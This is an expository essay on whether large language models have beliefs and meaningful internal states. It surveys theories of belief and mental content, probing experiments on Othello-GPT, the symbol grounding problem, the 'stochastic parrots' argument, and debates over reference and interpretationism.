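# Beliefs and understanding in language models, and theories of mental content

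## What is being asked when we ask whether a language model believes something

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People who use them, and many who build them, describe them as they describe other people, saying that a model knows some chemistry, thinks the user is a student, or believes something false about a minor politician. Philosophers and computer scientists dispute whether any such description is literally true. They disagree as much about what a belief is as about how the models work, and the main theories of belief set quite different conditions for having one.

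Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of France, and it replies that it is Paris. *Are language models rational?* (2024), a paper on coherence norms, lays out the simplest argument that the chatbot believes this. A model that answers correctly seems to know that Paris is the capital of France, and whoever knows something believes it. The paper then objects that carrying information is not enough for belief. A printed atlas carries the same information about Paris, and a thermometer carries information about the temperature, but nobody thinks either has beliefs. What would the chatbot need, beyond what the atlas has, for its reply to come from a belief?

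### Belief and its neighbours

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). The word doesn't imply faith or long reflection. Most of what people believe is mundane, such as that they have heads or that the mug is on the desk, and they rarely think about it.

Most philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, which is a stance that someone takes towards a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. For example, Ahmed might hope that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while someone else doubts it, fears it or believes it. These stances are the *attitudes*. The proposition is the *content* of the state, or what the state is about, and it determines the conditions under which the state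 is true or false.

It is easy to find the content of a machine's internal state and miss the attitude. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an engineer who finds the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a system cannot yet tell "kill humans" from "don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition would not tell the engineer which attitude the system has towards it. A system that represents an earthquake may have registered that one has happened, or may have one as its goal. So a researcher who found a state inside the chatbot with the content "Paris is the capital of France" would still not know whether the chatbot believes it.

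Belief differs from other attitudes partly in how it can go wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes the usual division between belief-like and desire-like attitudes by their "direction of fit". A belief ought to match the world, so someone who believes a falsehood has made a mistake, whereas someone who wants something that is not so has not made that kind of mistake. Some philosophers go further and hold that an attitude counts as a belief only if it is correct exactly when its content is true.

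Arguments about language models often confuse belief with closely related states and acts. The closest is knowledge, which the traditional analysis defines as justified true belief. Most later accounts amend that analysis but still treat belief as necessary for knowledge. Unlike knowledge, a belief can be false, so a chatbot that named Lyon as the capital of France might still believe what it output. A test of a model's accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether it has beliefs.

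A *credence* is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certain that the proposition is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). One standard way to measure it is with bets. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. It is unclear whether belief is just high credence. Someone with one ticket in a huge fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open, while firmly believing other things on weaker grounds. Language models constantly compute probabilities of words, which are easily confused with credences. A model may give "Paris" a low probability as the first word of its reply because the reply is more likely to begin with "The". In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, Millière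 and Buckner (2026) report two other philosophers' view that deriving a credence in a proposition from the probability of a string is an intractable "bridging problem".

A speaker who asserts that it is raining vouches for it, which is why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd even though both halves may be true. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore. The absurdity goes away if the speaker is only reading the sentence aloud from a worksheet, because the speaker is then not vouching for it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave such sentences to 12 language models and asked whether the speaker made sense. When the models reasoned before answering, they answered "yes" more often if the speaker was reading aloud than if the speaker was asserting. The average difference was 53 percentage points, compared with 6 points for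 an ordinary coherent sentence. Further tests suggested that the models were applying a remembered rule about the paradox and inferring little about what the speaker believed.

That experiment concerns how models judge somebody else's speech, not whether their own replies are assertions. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) sets out the conceptual objection that assertion is intentional speech, so a system without intentions does not assert. It also considers calling the output "quasi-assertion" and what the listener would lose if it were only that. A passenger can learn of a gate change from an airport loudspeaker whether a human employee or a computer makes the announcement. Similarly, a user can learn from a chatbot that Paris is the capital of France without first settling whether the chatbot believes it.

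*Acceptance* is a decision to proceed as though something were settled. A scientist may accept a theory as a basis for research while doubting that it is literally true. People can also believe something without accepting it, as when a careful person believes that a ladder is stable but declines to rely on it before testing it. If a user tells a chatbot to assume she lives in Texas and it works out her tax bill on that basis, it is doing something that resembles acceptance, and its calculation is not evidence that it has a belief about where she lives.

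A model's outputs can also be pretence. A model that ordinarily outputs that the Earth orbits the Sun will output the opposite when a user asks it to play Aristotle. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) induced 15 historical personas in language models and used probes to look for a matching change inside the models. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property, here truth, from a network's internal numbers. Under a role-playing prompt, the larger model gave in-character answers to every question about its identity, but the probe's output for claims such as the existence of the luminiferous aether changed little. They acknowledge that their probes may be detecting something other than belief, such as how likely a sentence is to appear in print. Even so, the result is a good reason not to infer a model's beliefs directly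 from its outputs.

### Beliefs in use and beliefs in store

Chalmers believes that Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep. A belief like this, which a person stores and can call on when needed, is *dispositional*, as most beliefs are most of the time. When the belief comes to mind and he uses it, for instance to answer a quiz question, it is *occurrent*.

A person can believe something without storing a separate record of it. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes, in a sense, that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and nobody supposes that the mind records each of these separately. The usual explanation is that people hold such beliefs implicitly, meaning that they can quickly derive them from something they have stored. Because quickness comes in degrees, the line between what someone believes implicitly and what she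 could merely work out is blurred, for machines as well as people.

### How a language model works

A language model operates on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "The cat sat on the", "mat" should get a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. To produce text such as a chatbot's reply, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating these steps many times.

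The model is a type of neural network called a transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then revises that vector through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, weighted by how relevant they are. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information about "class" to the vector for "it". The layer then processes each vector separately. The model uses the final token's vector from the last layer to calculate the probability of each possible next token.

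A language model computes with two sets of numbers. The *weights* determine how each layer transforms its input. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. The *activations* are the vectors and other values the network computes while it processes a particular text. Simon Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes activations as temporary states and weights as the more permanent record of what the model has learned.

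Training has two stages. In *pretraining*, developers run the network over an enormous collection of books, websites and computer code, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights after each batch to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably answer questions. *Post-training* turns it into a chatbot. Developers train it further on examples of good replies, then adjust it using rankings of its answers by people or other models. They also train many recent models to write out intermediate reasoning before answering.

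Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a language model believes nothing because it only predicts tokens. Post-training optimises the network for more than prediction, and the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. The objection is fair, but it shows only that the question is open.

The *context window* is the text that a model can take in at one time, usually the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. An *agent* is a larger system that joins a model to other software so that it can search the web, run programs or keep notes between sessions. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) argues that how appropriate the word "belief" is depends on additions like these. A simple text-only chatbot cannot check whether a pot is full of water. As a system gains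 the ability to process images and act in a range of ways, the paper argues, we can gradually use the word with less caution, because the system becomes more like the creatures whose behaviour the word was first used to explain.

### Stored commitments

A proposition could be located in three places in that machinery, the first of which is the weights. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) traces what happens when a model completes the words "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", and later steps combine the two into a representation of the player. The weights supply the stored association with basketball, which becomes active and shapes the next token. Chalmers draws the parallel with belief, saying that in a neural network dispositional attitudes would lie in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations.

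The second place is the context. Suppose a user mentions early in a conversation that she is allergic to nuts, and twenty messages later the chatbot suggests a recipe without them. The weights have not changed, so the information will be missing from a new conversation unless some other part of the system has saved it. The third place is external memory, where an agent would save the information, often as a sentence in a file. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) remarks that agents built this way satisfy the language of thought hypothesis, with English as the language. On this hypothesis, thinking consists of operations on inner sentences.

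To leave open whether any of these is a belief, we will use the term *stored commitment* for a proposition that a model's weights or memory dispose it to treat as true. A model treats a proposition as true when it gives answers that fit the proposition, draws conclusions from it and, if it can act, acts in ways that would make sense if the proposition were true. The chatbot we began with very probably has the stored commitment that Paris is the capital of France. Developers can also install a commitment deliberately, even a false one, for example by training a model further on invented documents.

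### What the theories ask for

Four theories say what would turn such a commitment into a belief.

*Interpretationism* holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well enough. *Functionalism* holds that a state is a belief because of its causal role (what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it produces). *Dispositionalism* holds that to believe that Paris is the capital of France is to have enough of the dispositions typical of someone who believes it, such as agreeing when asked and being surprised to learn otherwise. *Representationalism* holds that a system believes this only if it has an inner state with that content and uses the state in the way characteristic of belief.

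The four views overlap. A functionalist may also be a representationalist, and one can regard dispositionalism as functionalism restricted to a state's effects.

The question of whether a model believes something is often raised alongside the question of whether it understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the case of a child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" long before she grasps what doctors are, and who may half believe it for a time. Some understanding may be necessary for full belief, but belief and understanding are different. Many adults believe what physicists tell them about black holes while barely understanding it.

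The other question is whether a model is conscious, that is, whether it has any experiences. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, so someone can hold a belief without experiencing it at the time. A few philosophers do tie belief to consciousness, for instance by defining belief as a disposition to feel conviction. On that definition, a system that could never feel anything would believe nothing, but this follows from one contested theory and not from the meaning of the question.

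Much of the practical interest in whether language models have beliefs comes from the use of the notion in testing honesty, predicting behavior and judging harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and intends someone else to believe. Accordingly, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, compares a model's statements with its beliefs and scores their accuracy separately. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) examine whether attributing a degree of belief to a model lets an observer predict its responses to new prompts. On one account of harm, a being is worse off when its desires go unsatisfied. If that is right, whether a model has beliefs and desires bears on whether anyone can wrong it.

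## Whether a model's internal states are about anything

The belief that Paris is the capital of France is about Paris. If nothing inside a language model is about Paris, then on most theories the model has no belief about it, however reliable its answers are. (Interpretationists disagree, because they go by behaviour.)

Words get their meaning at least partly from what people think and intend. Explaining the meaning of thoughts in the same way would be circular, so philosophers have looked for relations that do not already involve meaning and that could make a state be about something. Theories that use such relations, for example causes, probabilities or a history of selection, are called *naturalistic* theories of content. Some philosophers think the search is hopeless, and that content is either basic or a product of conscious experience. Goldstein and Levinstein set those views aside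 because it is hard to say whether a machine could have content of that kind. They argue that a model's activations meet the conditions set by the naturalistic theories.

### A network trained on Othello moves

The theories are easiest to compare on a small case. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". Each token stood for one of the 60 squares where a player can put a disc. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, and nothing in its starting weights indicated which squares were neighbours.

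After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization does not explain the low error rate. In a separate run, the researchers left out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

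To test whether the network was keeping track of the board, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations alone. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares. Probes of the same kind, trained on a network with random weights, were wrong about 26%.

### Information

Fred Dretske held that a system can represent the world only if its states carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. On his strict definition, a state carries the information that p if and only if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability of p is 1. Other philosophers require only that the state make p more probable than it would otherwise be. A probe tests this weaker condition fairly directly, and Othello-GPT easily meets it. Dretske's condition is harder to check, because a probe's errors may come from limits of the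 probe rather than from information missing in the activations.

Information is too easy to come by. The moves and the rules together determine the board, so any state that preserves the moves carries full information about the board, even if nothing has worked out where the discs are. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules and compute the board itself. This was a real concern in the original experiment. Simple linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, were wrong about more than 20% of squares, hardly better than on a random network. Only more powerful nonlinear probes succeeded. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this left open the possibility that the probe, rather than the network, had computed the board.

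Later work largely removed that doubt. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of whoever is to move, rather than as black or white, as the original researchers had assumed. With the new labels, linear probes in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) were 90.8% accurate at the first layer, rising to 99.5% in later ones. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, which is too simple to work out which discs have flipped over the course of a game, so the network must have done most of that computation.

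A second difficulty is explaining error. Beliefs can be false, but if a state carries the information that p only when p is certain, the state can never occur while p is false. Dretske answered that a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of the subject's learning period, and that it can later occur even when p is false. Training is a natural learning period for a model, but few networks are perfect at the end of it, so the demand for certainty remains a problem.

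### Causes and effects

On causal theories, what a state is about depends on what causes it. In the crudest version, a state is about whatever causes it, so it can never be mistaken. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog with a neural state that flies trigger and that bees sometimes trigger too. On the crude theory, the state means "fly or bee", so the frog isn't wrong when a bee triggers it.

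Dennis Stampe tried to solve this by counting only the causes that operate under optimal conditions, when the mechanisms behind the state are working as they biologically should. Jerry Fodor's solution was *asymmetric dependence*. Zebras cause someone to think "zebra", and mules painted to look like zebras sometimes do too, but only because zebras do. If zebras stopped triggering the thought, painted mules would stop as well, but zebras would still trigger it if painted mules stopped. The thought is therefore about zebras, and someone who has it on seeing a painted mule is mistaken.

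Fodor's test seems to imply that certain activations in a language model are about the word "cat" rather than about cats. Cats cause people to write about cats, and the text causes the activations. If the word stopped triggering the activations, cats would no longer affect them either, but if all cats disappeared, the word would still trigger them. A similar argument would show that human thoughts about cats are about patterns on the retina. The usual reply is that cats affect us through so many different patterns that the animal is the only thing the patterns have in common. Some evidence suggests that the same reply can be made for models. Goldstein and Levinstein report research on Claude 3.5 Haiku which found that the same internal features respond to a concept in English, French and Chinese, with separate machinery for each language only at the last step. This is good evidence that the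 features are not about an English word, but weaker evidence that they are not about a kind of text.

Fodor also required that a representation affect what the system does. A probe cannot establish this, since it might be reading information that the network doesn't use. Li and colleagues therefore picked one square and, partway through a computation, adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different disc there. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise have used information about the old board. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position with the edit, compared with 2.68 without it. Another 1,000 positions were ones that no legal game can reach, so they could not have appeared in training. For these, the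 edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

These numbers show that the network uses the state that the probe reads. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* later achieved the same kind of control with simple vector arithmetic. These results leave open what the network uses the state *as*, and the remaining theories are attempts to answer that question.

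### Structure

A map represents a city partly because distances on the paper correspond to distances on the ground. Structural theories extend this idea to minds. On these theories, a set of internal states represents a set of things only if the relations among the states match those among the things.

Language models do surprisingly well by this standard. In one experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, small grids of zeros containing a single 1, with examples naming the 1's direction. After seeing only northerly and easterly examples, the model could name southerly and westerly positions, and it adapted when the researchers rotated the whole scheme. Similarly, given number codes for shades of red, it could supply codes for blues. In another study, a simple linear transformation could map the internal geometry of 12 text-only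 models on to that of 14 image-only networks. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, report that the match improved as the models got larger.

The standard objection is that such matches are too easy to find. Philosophers have known since the 1920s that, with enough freedom in choosing the relations, one can map almost any set of states on to almost any set of things. Even a natural-looking match may fit more than one subject matter. In its account of Othello-GPT, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) has to assume a convention that assigns each token to a square. If the tokens had instead recorded people taking seats in a small theatre, under rules with the same form as Othello's, the lists of tokens would have been identical, and so would the trained network. The network's structure therefore doesn't determine whether its states are about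 discs or theatregoers.

Millière and Buckner answer the general objection by arguing that a match counts only if the system exploits it, meaning that the system's success depends on the match. Othello-GPT meets this condition, as the edits to its activations show, and most contrived mappings do not. But the reply does not rule out the theatre example, because the network would be exploiting that match too. If anything settles the matter, it is the network's history, since its training data came from Othello. Most philosophers who appeal to structure accept that it needs to be supplemented with something like this.

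It is also unclear how accurately Othello-GPT represents the board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. Yet Millière and Buckner cite research that found no single compact procedure behind this, only a "bag of heuristics", meaning many local and sometimes conflicting rules whose combined output is usually right. That result weakens the claim that the network understands Othello as a whole more than the claim that it represents the board, since many separate rules can together represent the board.

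### Selection

According to *teleosemantic* theories, which Ruth Millikan, Dretske and Karen Neander developed in different forms, a state is about whatever it has the function of tracking, and it has that function because past selection favoured it for doing so. Neander's example is the toad. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and toads with these states caught more flies and left more offspring. On this view, the states therefore represent small, dark, moving things. This makes error easy to explain as a failure to perform a function well. Nerve cells in the visual cortex, for example, have the function of detecting edges, and they perform it badly when they fire with no edge in view.

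Training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error and changes those that do not, so it is a kind of selection, even though language models did not evolve. Goldstein and Levinstein note that mutation in nature is random whereas training adjusts weights in a chosen direction, but they argue, plausibly, that this difference does not matter. Either process explains why the system came to work as it does, and so provides a standard for its working properly.

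On a teleosemantic account, certain activations in Othello-GPT have the function of tracking the board, because training favoured weights that did so and thereby produced legal predictions. If those activations register a black disc where there is a white one, they misrepresent the board. Millière and Buckner suggest a way to test claims of this kind, using grammar as their example. Suppose a model follows a singular subject with a plural verb. A researcher can check whether a probe on the model's activations classifies the subject as plural, then edit the activations to "singular" and see whether the model produces the right verb. If the probe finds "plural" and the edit corrects the verb, the mistake very probably came from a false representation rather than a later fault in processing.

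Training compares the network's prediction only with the actual next token. For this reason, Patrick Butlin has doubted that next-token prediction could give a state the function of tracking anything outside language. Othello-GPT cannot settle this. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the board as an external state that the network follows, but that description is generous, because a program generated the 20 million games and no physical discs were involved. The earlier tokens completely determine which tokens may come next, so the rules of Othello are much like a grammar, as Goldstein and Levinstein concede. Unlike the Othello board, Paris and cats exist independently of what anyone writes, and no amount of text guarantees the truth about them.

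### The grounding objection

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. The learner could look up any string of characters but would find only more strings, never the things they stand for. Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem*. It is related to John Searle's Chinese room, though Searle's argument was about understanding. Harnad's argument, applied to language models, has three premises.

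1. A system's states are about things in the world only if something other than people's interpretations connects them to those things.
2. A system that receives nothing but symbols can connect its symbols only to other symbols.
3. A language model receives nothing but symbols.

Some argue that a language model's states are not about things in the world. In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller gave the best-known illustration of this argument. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, and eventually starts replying in place of one of them. It has never seen a coconut, so intuitively its replies about coconuts mean nothing to it, and a language model is supposed to be in the same position.

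Modern networks compute with vectors, where Harnad's machines used symbols. The vectors are not arbitrary, because words with similar uses get similar vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that Harnad's problem remains, since these similarities still hold only among words, and they call the new version the *vector grounding problem*. They also note that researchers use "grounding" for at least five things, including links between words and sensory images, among words, and between a sentence and a database. Only the connection between a representation and the thing it refers to answers Harnad's question. Cojocariu agrees with them on this point in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (2026), despite thinking that the problem remains unsolved.

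The octopus thought experiment is less persuasive than it looks. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would be unable to answer if asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now usually give plausible answers to questions like that, so Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story on the assumption that the humans might never notice the switch. Without the prediction, the argument rests on the intuition that the octopus doesn't understand, which not everyone shares. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what was producing the signals, much as physicists do about particles they cannot see. They cite an experiment by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on the output of a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to mirror the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. The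 result is impressive, but the match is again one of structure, and the theatre case shows that such a match leaves much open about what the activations are about.

Other replies dispute the premises. The simplest denies that symbols connect only to symbols, on the grounds that long causal chains also connect them to the world. Cats cause people to write about cats, and what people write shapes the model. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can still have thoughts about it because other people have told us about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as one more link in the chain of testimony.

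The comparison with a person who learns about uranium from a book is helpful but incomplete. That person has already seen metal and rocks and has many thoughts grounded in perception, which a text-only model lacks. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that many human concepts come entirely from testimony. This is true, but no person has acquired every concept that way. They also don't rest their case on the causal chain alone. A causal chain is not enough for representation, since every effect has one behind it and few effects represent their causes.

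Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model also needs a function that involves the world, and that post-training can supply one. Human raters rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, which depends on how things are rather than on which words tend to follow which. Training on those rankings gives the model the function of producing true statements, so when it produces a false one, it misrepresents. A model can have this function without being very accurate. Prey animals often react to predators that are not there, but their alarm states still represent predators. For models without such training, Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a more limited version of the argument, in which examples in a prompt set a standard of correctness that lasts only as long as the task.

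One worry is that raters reward what they *believe* to be true, so a false answer that fools them is rewarded as much as a true one, and a surprising truth may be rewarded less. The model's acquired function may therefore be to produce answers that raters accept, which raises the same problem as the frog and its flies and bees. A defender can reply that raters' judgments matter to the developer only because those judgments are usually right. The worry also weakens as training comes to rely on checks that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a piece of code runs. Looking back on their paper in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe two changes that help their argument: fine-tuning has become steadily more central to what models can do, and models now more often work inside systems that use tools.

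The remaining premise is that a language model receives only symbols, which is no longer true of many models. GPT-4o and Gemini take images as well as text and process both in a shared space of vectors. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the sceptic's argument may matter very little, even if it is right about text-only models.

Coelho Mollo and Millière give images less weight. A picture, like a word, enters the network as a list of numbers, and linking the vector for "cat" to the vectors for cat pictures does not explain what either is about. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lifetimes, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its words would have the richest possible links to the senses, but like a text-only model it would have only data that people had produced. They conclude that images are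 neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They are probably right, but they understate what images add. A photograph depends on the cat without a writer's opinion in between, which partly answers the objection that a model has no anchored thoughts to build on.

### Stochastic parrots

In 2021 Bender and several co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch together likely sequences of words without regard to what they mean. Goldstein and Levinstein find a serious teleosemantic argument in the phrase, which people often use as an insult. The argument is that a state represents something only if training selected it for tracking that thing. Training selects only for predicting the next token, which is not the same as tracking the world, so nothing in a language model represents the world.

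As the previous section noted, post-training selects for more than prediction. But even in pretraining, selection for prediction could give a model's internal states the function of representing the world. Natural selection favours only reproduction, yet hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped animals reproduce. Similarly, representing the world may help a model predict text about it. A model will continue a physics textbook better if it has learned some physics.

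Training did something of this kind in an experiment by Nanda and colleagues, who taught a network modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first the network memorised the examples, scoring 100% on those it had seen and poorly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had found a general method that nobody had built in, which amounts to placing the numbers on a circle and adding by rotation. It then discarded what it had memorised. Goldstein and Levinstein also point to abilities that nobody trained for directly, such as picking up a new task from a few examples. This reply seems weaker to me because, although such flexibility is hard to explain as parroting, it is little evidence of what the models' internal states are about.

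One part of the parrot argument still holds. Pretraining trains a model to predict what people write, so where people often write something false, a model does better by tracking the falsehood. A state that pretraining favoured might therefore have the function of tracking common opinion about Paris rather than the facts about Paris. Opinion and fact agree on most subjects, so it is hard to tell by experiment which one a state tracks. Probes meant to detect truth face the same difficulty.

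### Whether the words mean anything

Whether a model's words mean anything is a separate question from whether its internal states are about anything. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who knows no French reading French sentences aloud from a phonetic script. She has beliefs, but that doesn't settle whether the sentences mean anything when she says them. Conversely, a thermostat's display can be true or false even though nobody believes the thermostat has thoughts.

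Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would judge her statement false, even though her listeners, who can see that it is a cricket bat, would naturally take her to mean that. Her intention seems to have fixed what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any string of sounds or letters could belong to countless possible languages, and something has to determine which one the speaker is using. The intention need not be conscious, as long as a thought about the mammal explains why she used the word.

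Their case that models lack even these implicit intentions rests partly on how models process text. The software that splits text into tokens does so by frequency, not meaning, and "bat" gets the same vector whether it means the animal or the piece of sports equipment. But this is true only of the vector that enters the first layer. Attention then revises that vector using the surrounding words, so in later layers "bat" has different vectors in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. Starting with the same vector does not show that the model cannot distinguish the two meanings.

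Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument, which involves a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and which happens to produce the same texts. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights and outputs as a model trained on the English ones, so its weights cannot determine what its words mean. That is correct, but an *externalist*, who holds that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, can accept it, because on this view the models' different histories give their words different meanings.

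Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that if a language model belongs to a community that uses a name, the model's uses of that name refer to whatever the community's do. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. She has said something false about Peano (Gödel proved it), although she knows nothing true about him, because she picked up the name from a community that uses it for him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a name takes an intention to use it as others do. Saul Kripke, whose theory of names Mandelkern and Linzen rely on, also held this. In his example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor.

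Philosophers have proposed several ways around the intention requirement. Millière and Buckner describe Steffen Koch's proposal that a model's design can take the place of the intention, because developers build models to keep using words as they are used in the training data. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition can pass on a word's reference. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to libraries and copying machines, whose outputs inherit meaning from human authors, though they admit that this does not explain how a model can introduce a new name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopy has meaning because the copier preserves the text. A copy that was inaccurate enough would lose that meaning, and language models are not designed to copy text.

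*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* accepts part of that criticism. Training treats internet posts as data about word sequences rather than as sentences that someone meant, so the paper denies that a model inherits names through a chain of speakers. It argues instead that the designers' intentions give the outputs meaning. A bank's automatic email to "Samuel" refers to a particular customer, even though no employee has him in mind, because people set up the system to do this. On this view, if an exact duplicate of ChatGPT came about by accident, its outputs would be meaningless even if they were the same strings.

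This account works better for the email than for the chatbot. The bank has a customer record that settles which Samuel it is writing to. The developers of a chatbot have only a general intention that its answers be true and relevant, which does not pick out one of the millions of people called Muhammad. The conversation usually does, but then who the answer is about also depends on the model being sensitive to the conversation in the right way, and not only on the designers' intentions.

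Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not deny that people learn things from chatbots. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the reply mentions a bat, the user takes "bat" to mean the animal, because only that reading is relevant and likely to be true. They call this *ersatz meaning*, which users supply by treating the output as if a competent speaker had produced it. Whether they are right has limited bearing on whether models have beliefs. If the designers' intentions make the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" refer to Paris, it refers in much the way that a thermostat's display refers to the temperature, which is no reason to think that anything inside the model is about Paris.

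## Belief as what best predicts behaviour

When a friend picks up a bag and sets off towards the shop, the obvious explanation is that she believes it is open, and we can work this out without looking inside her head. Interpretationists hold that having a belief is nothing more than behaving in ways that the belief explains and predicts well. On this view, a language model has beliefs about Paris if someone can predict what it will do by crediting it with them, even if nobody can find a state that is about Paris among its activations.

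### Davidson's interpreter and Dennett's stances

The view comes partly from a thought experiment by W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a translator meeting speakers of a completely unknown language, with only their behaviour and surroundings to go by. Quine concluded that no single translation is the correct one, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. His student Donald Davidson replaced the translator with an interpreter, who has to work out what the speaker believes as well as what her words mean. The two are hard to separate. If she utters the same sentence whenever it rains, it may mean that it is raining, or that the sun is shining, if she is always wrong about the weather.

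Davidson's interpreter rules out the second reading by a principle of charity, which the encyclopedia's *Donald Davidson* divides into two. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs mostly fit together (coherence) and that they are mostly true of her surroundings (correspondence). Davidson thought that a creature would have no beliefs if no interpreter could make sense of its behaviour in this way. A chatbot is easier to interpret in one respect, because its replies are already in English. But a text-only model shares no surroundings with the interpreter, who therefore cannot observe how it responds to events such as rain.

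Daniel Dennett's account of belief starts from how we predict behaviour. Someone who wants to know a chess computer's next move could calculate it from the voltages in its circuits (the *physical stance*) or work it out from the program, assuming the machine runs as designed (the *design stance*). In practice, her best method is to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then look for its strongest move. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. *AI Wellbeing* quotes his claim that any system whose behaviour this method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

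Dennett defended the claim with a story about Martians who are so good at physics that they can predict every human movement from the motions of particles, without any notion of belief. An Earthling overhears a woman on the phone with her husband, who is bringing his boss home for dinner and will buy wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction after an immense calculation and cannot see how the Earthling did it. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which Dennett says that some patterns in human affairs persist despite physical variations. The Earthling would still be right if the husband took another road or went to a different shop.

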